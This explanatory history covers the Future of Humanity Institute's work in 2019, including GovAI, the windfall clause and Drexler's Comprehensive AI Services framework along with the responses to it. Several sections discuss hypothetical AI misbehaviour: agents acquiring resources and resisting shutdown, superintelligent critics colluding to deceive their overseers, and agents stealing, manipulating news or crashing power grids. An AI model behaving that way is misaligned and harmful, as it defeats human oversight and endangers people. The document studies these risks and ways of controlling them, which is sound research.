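# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2019: Comprehensive AI Services, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Centre for the Governance of AI

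## The institute in 2019 and the growth of its governance centre

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of human civilisation, especially catastrophes that might end them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. It was administratively part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and its researchers came from fields including philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. In 2019 the institute was near its largest size. That year it published a report by the engineer Eric Drexler that described advanced AI as a collection of services rather than one agent. The journal *Global Policy* published Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", about technologies that would devastate civilisation by default. FHI's AI governance group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI),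 hired staff and started a fellowship.

### From enhancement ethics to superintelligence

The fullest history of FHI is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's oral history that Sandberg warns is neither unbiased nor complete. By its account, FHI began with three years of funding from the technology author James Martin. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. By about 2010 the staff had come to think that other subjects mattered more. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014.

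A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. The book popularised the idea of a superintelligent agent, which chooses actions over time to bring about goals in the world. Two claims make that idea alarming. According to the orthogonality thesis, a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals have reason to do some of the same things along the way. For example, a system built to compute as many digits of pi as possible would do better with more computers and worse if somebody switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and to resist being switched off, though nobody gave it either aim. If it is also much more capable than the people around it, they may not be able to stop it.

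The argument assumes a single system with lasting goals and a wide range of action. FHI's technical researchers spent years on ways to make such a system safe, for instance by isolating it or designing it to accept correction. Drexler challenged that assumption in his 2019 report.

By then AI was the largest of several subjects at the institute. A recruitment notice listed its four most visible research areas as macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Macrostrategy was the institute's term for working out which present actions matter most for the very long-term future. In July 2019 *EA Organization Updates* (2019), a monthly round-up of news from groups in the effective altruism movement, carried FHI's call for researchers at several levels of seniority. The list of fields had grown to twelve and included nanotechnology, the philosophy of mind, and "transparency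 and surveillance". In his paper of that year, Bostrom gave surveillance a large role in preventing catastrophe.

### The year's money and programmes

The expansion depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was already FHI's most important backer. In 2018 it had recommended awards worth up to £13,328,434 over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, published the terms and revised the amounts in June and September 2019. About $12.1 million was firm, and the rest depended on whether FHI managed to hire. The largest amounts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

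The package came to at most roughly £4.4 million a year. By comparison, James Martin's school at Oxford had given FHI £1.3 million in total from 2006 to 2012. Sandberg writes that the gift behind the package was the largest the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but that much of it went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

FHI announced Cotton-Barratt's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, in June 2018, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and 2019 was its first full year. It was a response to a recruiting problem. Many people applied for FHI posts, Sandberg recalls, but the staff often found them too attached to a narrow topic and not interested enough in connecting it to anything else. The programme paid early-career people a salary for two years and left most of their time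 free. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a description written for later applicants, scholars could do up to four supervised six-week projects a year, then spend three to six months of the second year on something larger. They did not have to do research for most of that time, or become researchers afterwards.

In 2019, research scholars helped to run summer schools, gave evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry on infectious disease and bioweapons, and co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained system might come to pursue a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. The paper belongs to the tradition of treating AI systems as agents, which Drexler, also at the institute, was questioning. When the first ten scholars left in 2020, eight made their plans public. Three of those eight took posts at the Future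 of Humanity Institute, according to its *Next steps for departing research scholars*.

A second scheme, the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, offered up to eight awards to doctoral students starting in the 2019-20 academic year, in subjects from computer science to public policy. Candidates first had to win a place in an ordinary Oxford department. FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply, and those it chose received full funding, a desk at the institute and access to the scholars' programme. This let FHI support people in fields where it could not grant a degree.

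FHI's research in 2019 ranged well beyond AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published an upper bound on the natural rate of human extinction, from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If nature had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the probability of lasting that long would be about one in 500 million, so the true natural rate is very likely far lower. But survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors are around to do the calculation. FHI had worked on this problem for years, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to allow for it. Sandberg counts their result as a strong case that the risks people create are larger than those nature poses, which is also the background to Bostrom's worry about technology.

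In September, Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a sibling institute at Cambridge, led a session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game about strategic choices in AI development. The two institutes also jointly advised a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, according to CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019). In November, the round-up *EA Organization Updates* (2019) noted a paper by Vojtěch Kovařík and FHI's Ryan Carey on AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue before a human judge. Kovařík and Carey built a mathematical framework for analysing when telling the truth is the winning strategy.

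A floor plan from October 2019 shows the offices at what Sandberg calls "the point of maximal density". Around its peak, the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and research meetings were standing room only.

### GovAI's growth

The governance group grew more visibly than any other part of FHI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had joined in 2017 to set it up. The rationale was that a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if companies and governments had no reason to adopt it. In its report for 2018, the group, known as GovAI, counted five full-time researchers and announced that it would call itself a centre rather than a programme, partly to signal that it would grow. For 2019 it reported a core team of seven and a network of 16 research affiliates and collaborators. A year later it had nine researchers and a network of 21.

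The GovAI Fellowship began in 2019 and drew over 250 applications for a summer cohort of five. Many people wanted to enter the field, but there were very few places for them.

GovAI listed one major report and nine academic publications for 2019, and two major reports and 15 academic publications for 2020. Adding up the yearly counts would count some work twice. The windfall clause paper, discussed below, and the work on American public opinion are on the lists for both 2019 and 2020. Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world is on the 2018 list as a manuscript and on the 2019 list as an article.

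GovAI also worked to reach officials and the public that year. Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI policy, testified in Washington with Helen Toner before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and his newsletter of translations from Chinese passed 6,000 subscribers. Oxford Talks, the university's events calendar, lists GovAI seminars in May and June 2019 with Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, on the dangers of pursuing technological superiority; the political scientist Michael Horowitz, on autonomous weapons; and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

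### What Americans thought about AI

GovAI's major report of 2019 was *US Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*, by Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, based on a YouGov survey of 2,000 Americans. Few people had studied the subject, so Zhang and Dafoe chose breadth over depth. They asked about automation at work, international cooperation, how much people trusted various actors to develop and to regulate AI, and how likely and how important different governance problems seemed. They compared the answers with older surveys and surveys from other countries.

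A random sample of 2,000 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers and adjusts the results to match the population, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, but a survey of this size can still show what most people think. It is less reliable for smaller groups, with a margin of more than four points among 500 respondents.

An overwhelming majority thought that AI should be carefully managed. Zhang then looked at police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms, and lethal autonomous weapons in a report for the Brookings Institution, but found no consensus on how to regulate them.

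The two results are compatible. Respondents could agree that AI should be "carefully managed" without giving anything up or saying who would have to, whereas a rule about facial recognition requires a choice between privacy and policing. The survey is therefore good evidence that a politician in 2019 could speak in favour of managing AI without offending many voters. It is much weaker evidence of support for any particular law, and a broad survey with a few questions on each topic could hardly have provided stronger evidence.

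### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Carrick Flynn and three GovAI colleagues considered what to do if one company earns an enormous share of the world's income from AI. They proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise that an AI developer makes in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits, but only if those profits reach an unprecedented level.

Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and a company signs a clause with these invented rates: nothing on annual profits up to 1% of world output, 10% on profits between 1% and 2%, and 50% on anything beyond. A profit of $60 billion would make it one of the most profitable companies in the world, but it would still owe nothing. With a profit of $3 trillion, it would owe nothing on the first trillion, $100 billion on the second and $500 billion on the third, for a total of $600 billion, or a fifth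 of its profit.

The idea doesn't rely on generosity alone, because companies would make the promise before any of them knows whether it will have to pay. If the managers in the example put the chance of such a year at one in 10,000, the expected cost of the promise for that year is $60 million, which a large company might accept for the sake of goodwill with its staff and with governments. After the windfall has arrived, the same promise would cost $600 billion, and the company would have little reason to make it.

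The firm also has every reason to break the contract. A firm that takes in 3% of the world's output may be able to outspend the people trying to enforce the contract, or move its profits to an affiliate that never signed. A rival that refused to sign would keep all its profits. O'Keefe's separate technical report, *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, addressed part of this problem. It started from the worry that a transition to advanced AI could leave earlier agreements useless or even harmful, and drew on legal theory for ways to write contracts that would hold up. Better drafting helps when the world has changed in ways the parties did not foresee, but it helps less when one party has become too powerful to sue, and the clause then seems to need a government to enforce it.

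A conference on AI, ethics and society accepted the paper by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2019, and they presented it in New York the following February. The full report appeared in the same quarter, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2020). GovAI credits the project with inspiring the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a body in which companies and non-profit groups discuss AI policy. This is an influence on policy discussion rather than a commitment signed by a company.

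### Harm without a culprit or a fault

In an article for the website *Lawfare*, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI can be dangerous through its effect on the political, social and economic structures in which people make decisions. They called these risks structural. People in AI safety usually divided risks into misuse, where somebody uses an AI system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division directs attention to one moment and to whoever or whatever went wrong in it.

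Two nuclear powers might each rely on hidden missiles to deter the other. If better AI for analysing satellite and sensor data lets both sides find more of them, each has to fear losing its missiles in a first strike, and so has more reason to launch early in a crisis. This pressure exists even if the software works as its engineers intended, no one uses it for a purpose their government would call illegitimate, and the leaders on both sides are competent and want peace. If war follows, an investigator may find no malfunction or wrongdoing that explains it.

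Existing structures also affect the risks of AI. A company that expects a rival to release a product next month may cut its testing short. If the product then fails, the failure is an accident at the level of the code, but market pressure caused the hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman of FHI had modelled a version of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which showed how a winner-takes-all contest can push developers to choose speed over caution.

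The distinction matters because it changes the remedy. Restricting access to a system helps prevent misuse, and better engineering helps prevent accidents, but neither would reassure the two nuclear powers. They would need something like an arms control agreement, or missiles that are harder to find. Still, the structural category is very wide. Almost any accident has some economic pressure in its history, and if that is enough to make a risk structural, the term no longer distinguishes one risk from another. It is more useful as a question about any case (would the danger remain if everyone meant well and everything worked?) than as a third category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come close to this view when they say that apparent accidents and misuse can have structural causes.

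Other GovAI work that year concerned policy tools. Cihon examined technical standards, the specifications agreed by bodies such as ISO and IEEE, and found that leading AI laboratories with an interest in safety were conspicuously absent from the process. Cihon also led GovAI's part in a joint submission to the US government on standards. Jade Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer studied export controls, which some US officials hoped would preserve an American lead in AI, and concluded from history that they were at best a niche tool for a technology with both civilian and military uses. Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel published their study of the offence-defence balance, which is relevant to Bostrom's hypothesis.

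### Separation and closure

FHI's peak was short. Staff went home when the pandemic came in early 2020, and they were still away when the institute moved out of its crowded offices. That same year, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of bureaucracy called the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

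GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions. FHI also lost lead researchers, and then most of the younger ones, to posts elsewhere, and the hiring freeze prevented it from replacing them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

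This account comes from the institute's own staff, and the faculty would presumably give a different one. Timelines Wiki, a secondary source, lists administrative disagreements and controversies over the institute's research direction and affiliations among the causes of the closure. The order of events supports Sandberg on one point, because the freeze began more than three years before the closure and an institute that cannot hire will shrink.

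GovAI continued after FHI closed. In 2024 Sandberg described it as one of the leading institutions in AI governance, a field that had grown from a small team at FHI into a worldwide network of think tanks and research institutes. Sandberg has an interest in the matter, but others share his view of GovAI.

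## Drexler's case that advanced AI will be services, not one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could match and then exceed people at every kind of task without anyone building the single goal-driven machine that Bostrom had described. The work began as a series of Google Docs that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. He presented it at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), reduce the argument to a short chain of questions and answers. FHI published the collected documents that month as Technical Report 2019-1. By 12 January, Ngo had responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), calling the ideas important but many of the conclusions doubtful.

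The report still reads like a collection, with 40 overlapping sections and terms that shift a little between them, for which Drexler apologises in the preface. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent is a single agent with general ability at or above the human level. An AI service is a system described by the task it performs for a user, whatever its internal design. Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is Drexler's name for a growing set of services that together could cover any task, including developing new services.

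### Recursive improvement without a self-improving machine

People worried about superintelligence usually assume that AI will become able to automate all human tasks, a few at a time. Drexler's argument starts from the same assumption. AI research consists of human tasks, so AI will automate it a few tasks at a time as well, and each piece of automation will speed up work on the next. This process is called recursive improvement, and the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that it could lead to an "intelligence explosion".

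Drexler thought that AI research gave no reason to expect an intelligence explosion inside one machine that redesigns itself, as later writers often pictured it. The research consists of separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. A program that searches for better neural networks might find one that improves chip design, and the faster chips would then shorten the next search, without any program rewriting itself. This process could produce an AGI agent, but it doesn't need one to work.

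By 2017 researchers had already used machine learning to find better network designs and training procedures. People still had to decide what the programs should search through, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time. But he thought even partial automation could greatly speed up research.

He also denied that the speed of the research would force people out of it. They can set its goals and monitor its results without taking part in every step. A new training algorithm has no effect on the outside world until somebody uses it in a product, so people can do their slower, more careful work on the products.

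Drexler's conclusion depends on his opening assumption that AI can automate every human task. Anyone who doubts this may also doubt that AI can automate research. But people who already expect superintelligence can hardly reject the assumption, and they will have to explain why the improvement must happen inside an agent.

### General intelligence as a service

Drexler argues that AI services can be general even if no single service can do everything, because together they can develop new abilities. On his slides, he writes that the C in CAIS (comprehensive) "does the work of" the G in AGI (general). Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts how many beds it will need next week, and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks the hospital to clarify it. Other services propose a design, train the system, test it and monitor it in use. If this works for any request, the services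 together can do whatever an AGI agent could do for its users.

The claim that CAIS could provide any service an AGI agent could is partly true by definition. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide a service outside CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for instance as infeasible. The open engineering question is whether services can find, combine and create other services smoothly enough. Drexler sketched one approach, in which developers represent tasks and services as points in the same mathematical space, so that a new task lands close to the services that suit it. The online retailer Alibaba already matched customers with products in roughly this way, with billions of items. If no existing service were close to a task, a development service would build one, with a delay.

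The hospital's predictor doesn't need the ability to build predictors. Drexler stresses this separation between developing a system and using it, which he thinks the human case obscures because the same person both learns and performs. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, but an expert who could no longer form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate learning from performance when they train a system, freeze it and release it.

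Separating development from use has practical advantages. A thousand self-driving cars that send their data to one development centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and every car gets the improved software. The centre can use far more computing power for training than any car could carry. Developers can also test a version before release and know that the cars on the road run that same version, which they could not know if the software kept changing itself.

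### The translation example

Drexler's main example of a safe and potentially superintelligent service is translation. A translation system takes in a text, outputs a translation, and stops. Doing this very well would require broad knowledge, such as chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, or some understanding of emotions, customs and institutions to translate a novel. Google had already trained a single network on 12 language pairs, and researchers found that it represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages.

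Even with superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, the translation system would have no reason to acquire computers or resist being switched off, unlike the system that computes digits of pi. Its task is to translate one text with a fixed amount of time and computing power, and taking over a data centre next year would not help it translate a sentence due in half a second. Drexler writes that components trained for efficiency as well as quality will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", because their developers penalise any computation used for something other than the task.

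Drexler supports his case with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and so with a goal of limited scope. He argues that the instrumental convergence thesis therefore applies less widely than people often assume, because it concerns goals about the future, and many useful tasks end when the system delivers its output.

But a narrow subject isn't enough to make a task bounded. Drexler recalls a remark from about 1990 by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. "Best possible" sets no limit on time or materials. The translator's task, by contrast, has a deadline and a budget, and nothing that happens after the output counts towards the task.

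Drexler believed that essentially all practical tasks have such limits or could have them. He called it an open question how many would fit the pattern of translation. Running a company to make as much money as possible clearly doesn't fit, and he said that applying broad knowledge to that goal could create enormous risks.

### What an AGI agent would add

Drexler argues in his twelfth section, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", that people would have little reason to build an AGI agent if services can do all this. He knew of two reasons to expect agents anyway. The first is that self-improving AI might turn into an agent almost unavoidably, but automated research could improve AI without producing one. The second is that agents might be so useful that somebody could not resist building them, but a service that develops new services could be general without being an agent. Armies, companies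 and hospitals want particular things done, and it makes little difference to them whether an agent does them.

Drexler tested the claim on medical research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler instead divided the work among different systems, with some modelling tumours and others planning experiments or comparing funding proposals. Physicians, patients and regulators would still take part in decisions, partly because the law requires it. An AGI agent would need all the same abilities. Combining them in one agent would make none of them simpler, and it would make it harder for developers to test the parts separately, reuse the good ones or have one system criticise another.

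Drexler accepted that competition favours handing control to machines where speed is decisive, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But strategic plans unfold over months or years, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person several excellent options. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, if only because they would want to.

Drexler thought that curiosity and long-standing ambition would drive people to build AGI agents, and that they would probably succeed "unless actively prevented". But he expected these agents to arrive in a world that already had services of superintelligent quality, some of which could guard against dangerous agents.

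### Why many systems need not act as one

A natural objection is that enough services working together are one large agent. People who say this often have in mind a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. The theorem applies to an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. For such an agent, some function u gives every outcome x a number, its utility, and the agent always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes, where p(x) is the probability of x. The theorem does not by itself imply that any rational superintelligence would reshape the world to make u as high as possible.

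Drexler points out that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts satisfies them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with another. A translation system can satisfy them with a utility function that covers only the text it is given.

Drexler relies on the game-theoretic result that a group of utility maximisers need not maximise anything as a group. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example. In one version, two services can each share data or withhold it. If both share, each gains 3, and if both withhold, each gains 1. If only one withholds, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other does, each service gains more by withholding, so both end up with 1. A single agent choosing for both, and valuing their gains equally, would have both share, and each would gain 3. Drexler also points out that a client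 can ask one service for its opinion of a competitor's answer, which is impossible if the two are really one.

That possibility matters most when systems are too capable for people to check without help. Drexler wanted to ask superintelligent systems about AI safety, including how to control such systems. The usual objection was that the systems would cooperate to deceive whoever asked. Around 1990, Minsky encouraged him to write up a solution, but he put it off for over 25 years.

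Drexler's solution is to prevent the conditions for collusion. A few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see each other's moves might well collude. Developers can instead use many systems with different training and aims, including critics that look for faults. They can give each system only the information its task requires, and run fixed copies that keep no memory between questions and so cannot build up an agreement. They can also set up the process so that one dissenting critic is enough to expose a lie.

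Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of going along with a deceptive answer. If the critics decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 35% with ten critics and about 0.5% with fifty. But if the fifty are near-copies of one system, they will tend to decide alike, and the chance stays close to 90%. The scheme therefore depends heavily on diversity among the systems. Drexler also considered a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like them must exist and cooperate with them without communicating. He replied that they would also infer that different systems exist, including hostile judges, and would conclude that deception was too risky.

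### Forecast and advice

Drexler says in his fourth section that the model is both a description and a recommendation, and the slides call it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He describes AI as advancing through increasingly automated research, with products that perform particular tasks, and says this can continue up to the superintelligent level. He recommends that developers deliberately keep to this pattern by giving components bounded tasks, separating the products from the systems that make them, and using competing systems as checks. He also recommends training models to predict what people would approve of, from news, fiction, law and other records of human opinion, and using these models to screen plans. Drexler considers it fortunate that his recommendation overlaps with what developers already do, since they will adopt a safety practice more readily if it doesn't slow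 them down.

Drexler often writes that something "will (or readily could)" happen, such as superintelligent services arriving before superintelligent agents. This can make it hard to tell whether he is making a forecast, which events could refute, or claiming only that an outcome is feasible if people choose it. Most of his case for safety needs only the second, weaker claim, together with developers who follow his advice.

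### The hardware estimate

The advice is more urgent if computers are already fast enough to run software as capable as a person, and Drexler thought they probably were. He estimated that a machine running at 1 PFLOP/s, a million billion arithmetic operations a second, equals or exceeds the basic functional capacity of the human brain. In 2017 NVIDIA introduced a machine of about that speed for $150,000.

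Drexler estimated how many brains a 1 PFLOP/s machine matches in capacity by comparing tasks, whereas other estimates had started from how much computing it takes to imitate neurons. He took a task that a computer and a part of the brain both do, and worked out what fraction of the machine the computer's version uses. Then he estimated what fraction of the brain's activity an equivalent task would take. Dividing the brain's fraction by the machine's gives the machine's capacity in brains.

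One of his comparisons uses a Google network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. At ten pictures a second, it needs about 10 billion operations a second, or 1/100,000 of the machine's capacity. The visual cortex makes up more than a tenth of the brain. If the network's work corresponds to about 1% of the visual cortex, and so to about 1/1,000 of the brain, the machine has the capacity of about 100 brains. Comparisons using other tasks put the machine's capacity at between 10 and 1,000 brains.

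The 1% is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its being accurate. The machine would still match one brain if the network's work corresponded to only 0.01% of the visual cortex. A more serious problem is that the cortex and the network do somewhat different jobs, since even early vision in people draws on context and on feedback from higher levels. Drexler acknowledges this and treats the comparison as approximate. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate the brain can be far higher. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures, for emulation at different levels of detail, imply that the same machine has anywhere from one brain's capacity down to a ten-millionth of it. But a computer may be able to do the brain's work without copying its cells.

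This meant that when the software came, affordable machines could use it to think faster than people do, and society might have little time to adjust. In 2017, nobody yet had the software that would let a $150,000 machine think like a person.

### The risks Drexler listed

Drexler expected familiar dangers such as crime, economic disruption and military instability to arrive sooner than most people thought, because automating AI research could make AI advance surprisingly fast. People could use AI services to do harm deliberately. They could also do harm without meaning to, since one person's service may threaten another's job, privacy or security. Both sides of such a conflict may have legitimate interests, which makes it a political problem as much as a technical one.

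People would like some of the services that harm them. Companies already used AI to make games more addictive, and the developers of the chatbot XiaoIce trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and keep them talking as long as possible. Drexler thought that advanced AI would create enormous scope for such products, and that the question of how to limit them might be intractable.

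Comprehensive services would also make dangerous agents easier to build, because a service that can develop anything can develop an unsafe AGI agent. Drexler proposed that societies defend themselves by using superintelligent services to prepare security systems in advance, and by continuously monitoring what potentially hostile actors are physically able to do.

Agent-like behaviour might also emerge from services that nobody designed as an agent. Drexler saw no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and asked researchers who study agents to help identify which combinations of services were risky. He thought a particularly difficult problem was that people might deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals. His example was a system with full access to the internet and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's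 shares would fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

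## Where Drexler and critics disagreed, and what later AI shows

Most people who responded to Drexler in 2019 accepted much of his forecast. In a summary posted on 8 January, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that services would come before any AGI agent, but he expected that once someone could build such an agent, it would outperform the services at most tasks.

Richard Ngo, who responded four days later, thought services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all. He suggested that a network might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

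The economist Robin Hanson sided with Drexler in February. He had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough for one small project to overtake the world. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, that AI is safer if they are divided among many narrow services, often from separate firms.

The blogger Scott Alexander published *Book Review*, his review of the report, on 27 August 2019. Drexler's picture seemed so much like common sense to him that he worried about having missed it when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. But people who saw a draft of the review still thought Bostrom was right, and Alexander came to no firm conclusion.

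### One general system or many specialised ones

Shah based his main objection on the recent history of AI. Engineers used to build vision systems in stages, with one program to find edges, say, and another to group them into shapes. They then found that a single network trained "end to end", from the raw picture to the final label, usually did better. Shah thought the same had happened with language and was starting to happen in robotics. He expected structured services to arrive first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as data and computing power grew.

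Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that writes essays. He accepted that an advanced system might have separate parts, but thought that training would find better parts, and better connections between them, than people could design or even understand. Drexler's argument requires each part to do a known task. Ngo pointed out that without this requirement, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the lobes together make a person.

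Drexler replied to Shah by email, and Shah published extracts. Drexler thought people expect an agent to be more integrated, flexible and efficient than services because they picture it as a single box and overlook the machinery it would need inside.

Hanson argued from economics that people who expected one big AI were repeating an old mistake. Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge until a few firms ran almost everything. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its other decisions or is hard to write a contract for, but otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to ask why AI would be one big system, but Ngo had offered an explanation, since writing his essay was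 work that needed close coordination.

Language models later supported the critics more than Drexler on where ability comes from. A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a network trained to predict the next word in a text. By 2023 a single model of this kind could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

That year Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He concluded that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology now provided many of them. One network could evidently hold a broad range of abilities, and he conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services.

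Drexler defended his view by arguing that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model to a task with further training or with instructions, and the result may be cheaper and more reliable. He cited research in which small models trained for one task beat much larger general ones. In June 2025 he published an essay on specialisation in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, with the summary "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

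Drexler's model fits later AI well partly because it defines services so broadly. A language model that translates a letter counts as a translation service, and it would be hard to find a useful AI that didn't fit the model. But Drexler also expected general ability to come from combining narrower systems, and so far most of it has come from training very broad ones.

A commenter on Shah's post had described a middle case. A keyboard corrector, a text classifier and a translator could remain separate services but all use the same language-modelling service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah agreed that this was possible, and thought the main drawback would be that the shared representation would be harder to interpret. Today's arrangement is similar, except that developers usually train the shared model first and adapt it afterwards.

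Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by giving a coordinated group of specialised models and one general model the same budget, then comparing them on broad tasks that neither was prepared for. Shah's view implies that the general model should do better, and that its lead should grow with computing power. Another commenter suggested a smaller experiment in which researchers would train one network to play a video game and another to translate Greek, connect their inner layers, and see whether training uses the connections.

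### Whether people want agents with open-ended goals

Drexler expected people to want particular jobs done, and saw little reason for them to build an agent with open-ended goals. Ngo thought competition would give them a reason. In his example, once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company no longer needs the executive. It may then combine the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

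Ngo also argued from the example of humans, the only known case of general intelligence, who are agents with open-ended goals. Drexler rejects this kind of inference. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-time reader, describes the rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking. Drexler argued in 2023 that an organism has to persist and act in its environment to survive, but developers can choose whether an AI system does either.

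Alexander thought that if agents were more effective, that alone would create demand for them. In his example, a system built with 2019 technology and told to make paperclips would study how people had made them before, then give somebody a plan that might improve production by 10%. If an agent could do much better, there would be pressure to build it. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander wrote that he did not understand why.

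Drexler's approach also takes time, because people have to divide a goal such as curing cancer into narrower goals and check each one. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months. In a passage that Hanson quoted, McCluskey could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use an agent, but he found the cancer example "close enough to be unsettling".

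In the comments on Shah's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone would need a new kind of machine to get an agent, when they could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and give both access to the internet. Drexler's plan for defence relied on a period when people had superintelligent services but nobody yet had a superintelligent agent. If the services were so easy to turn into an agent, there might be no such period.

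Shah answered that Drexler would probably not call Dai's combination an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system to pursue one long-term goal and people could read its plans before it acted on them. But Shah agreed that the disagreement was important and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. In the same discussion, McCluskey thought Drexler was counting on senior decision-makers to restrict access to the most powerful planning services. This would work only if fairly responsible organisations developed the services well before anyone else had something equally powerful. McCluskey considered that assumption plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

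Developers have since built agents much as Dai described. A language model chooses a step, such as running a program or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries it out. The software returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a system of services.

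Some of his readers thought they had such an argument. One wrote that services might do everything the productive economy needs, but that a person who simply wants more money would greatly value an agent that earns it without supervision. Another thought that a single agent with a view of the whole situation could react faster in a conflict than an organisation of services could, so defenders would need their own agents. A third doubted this, arguing that military officers would prefer a swarm of cheap drones to the cleverest possible robot dog.

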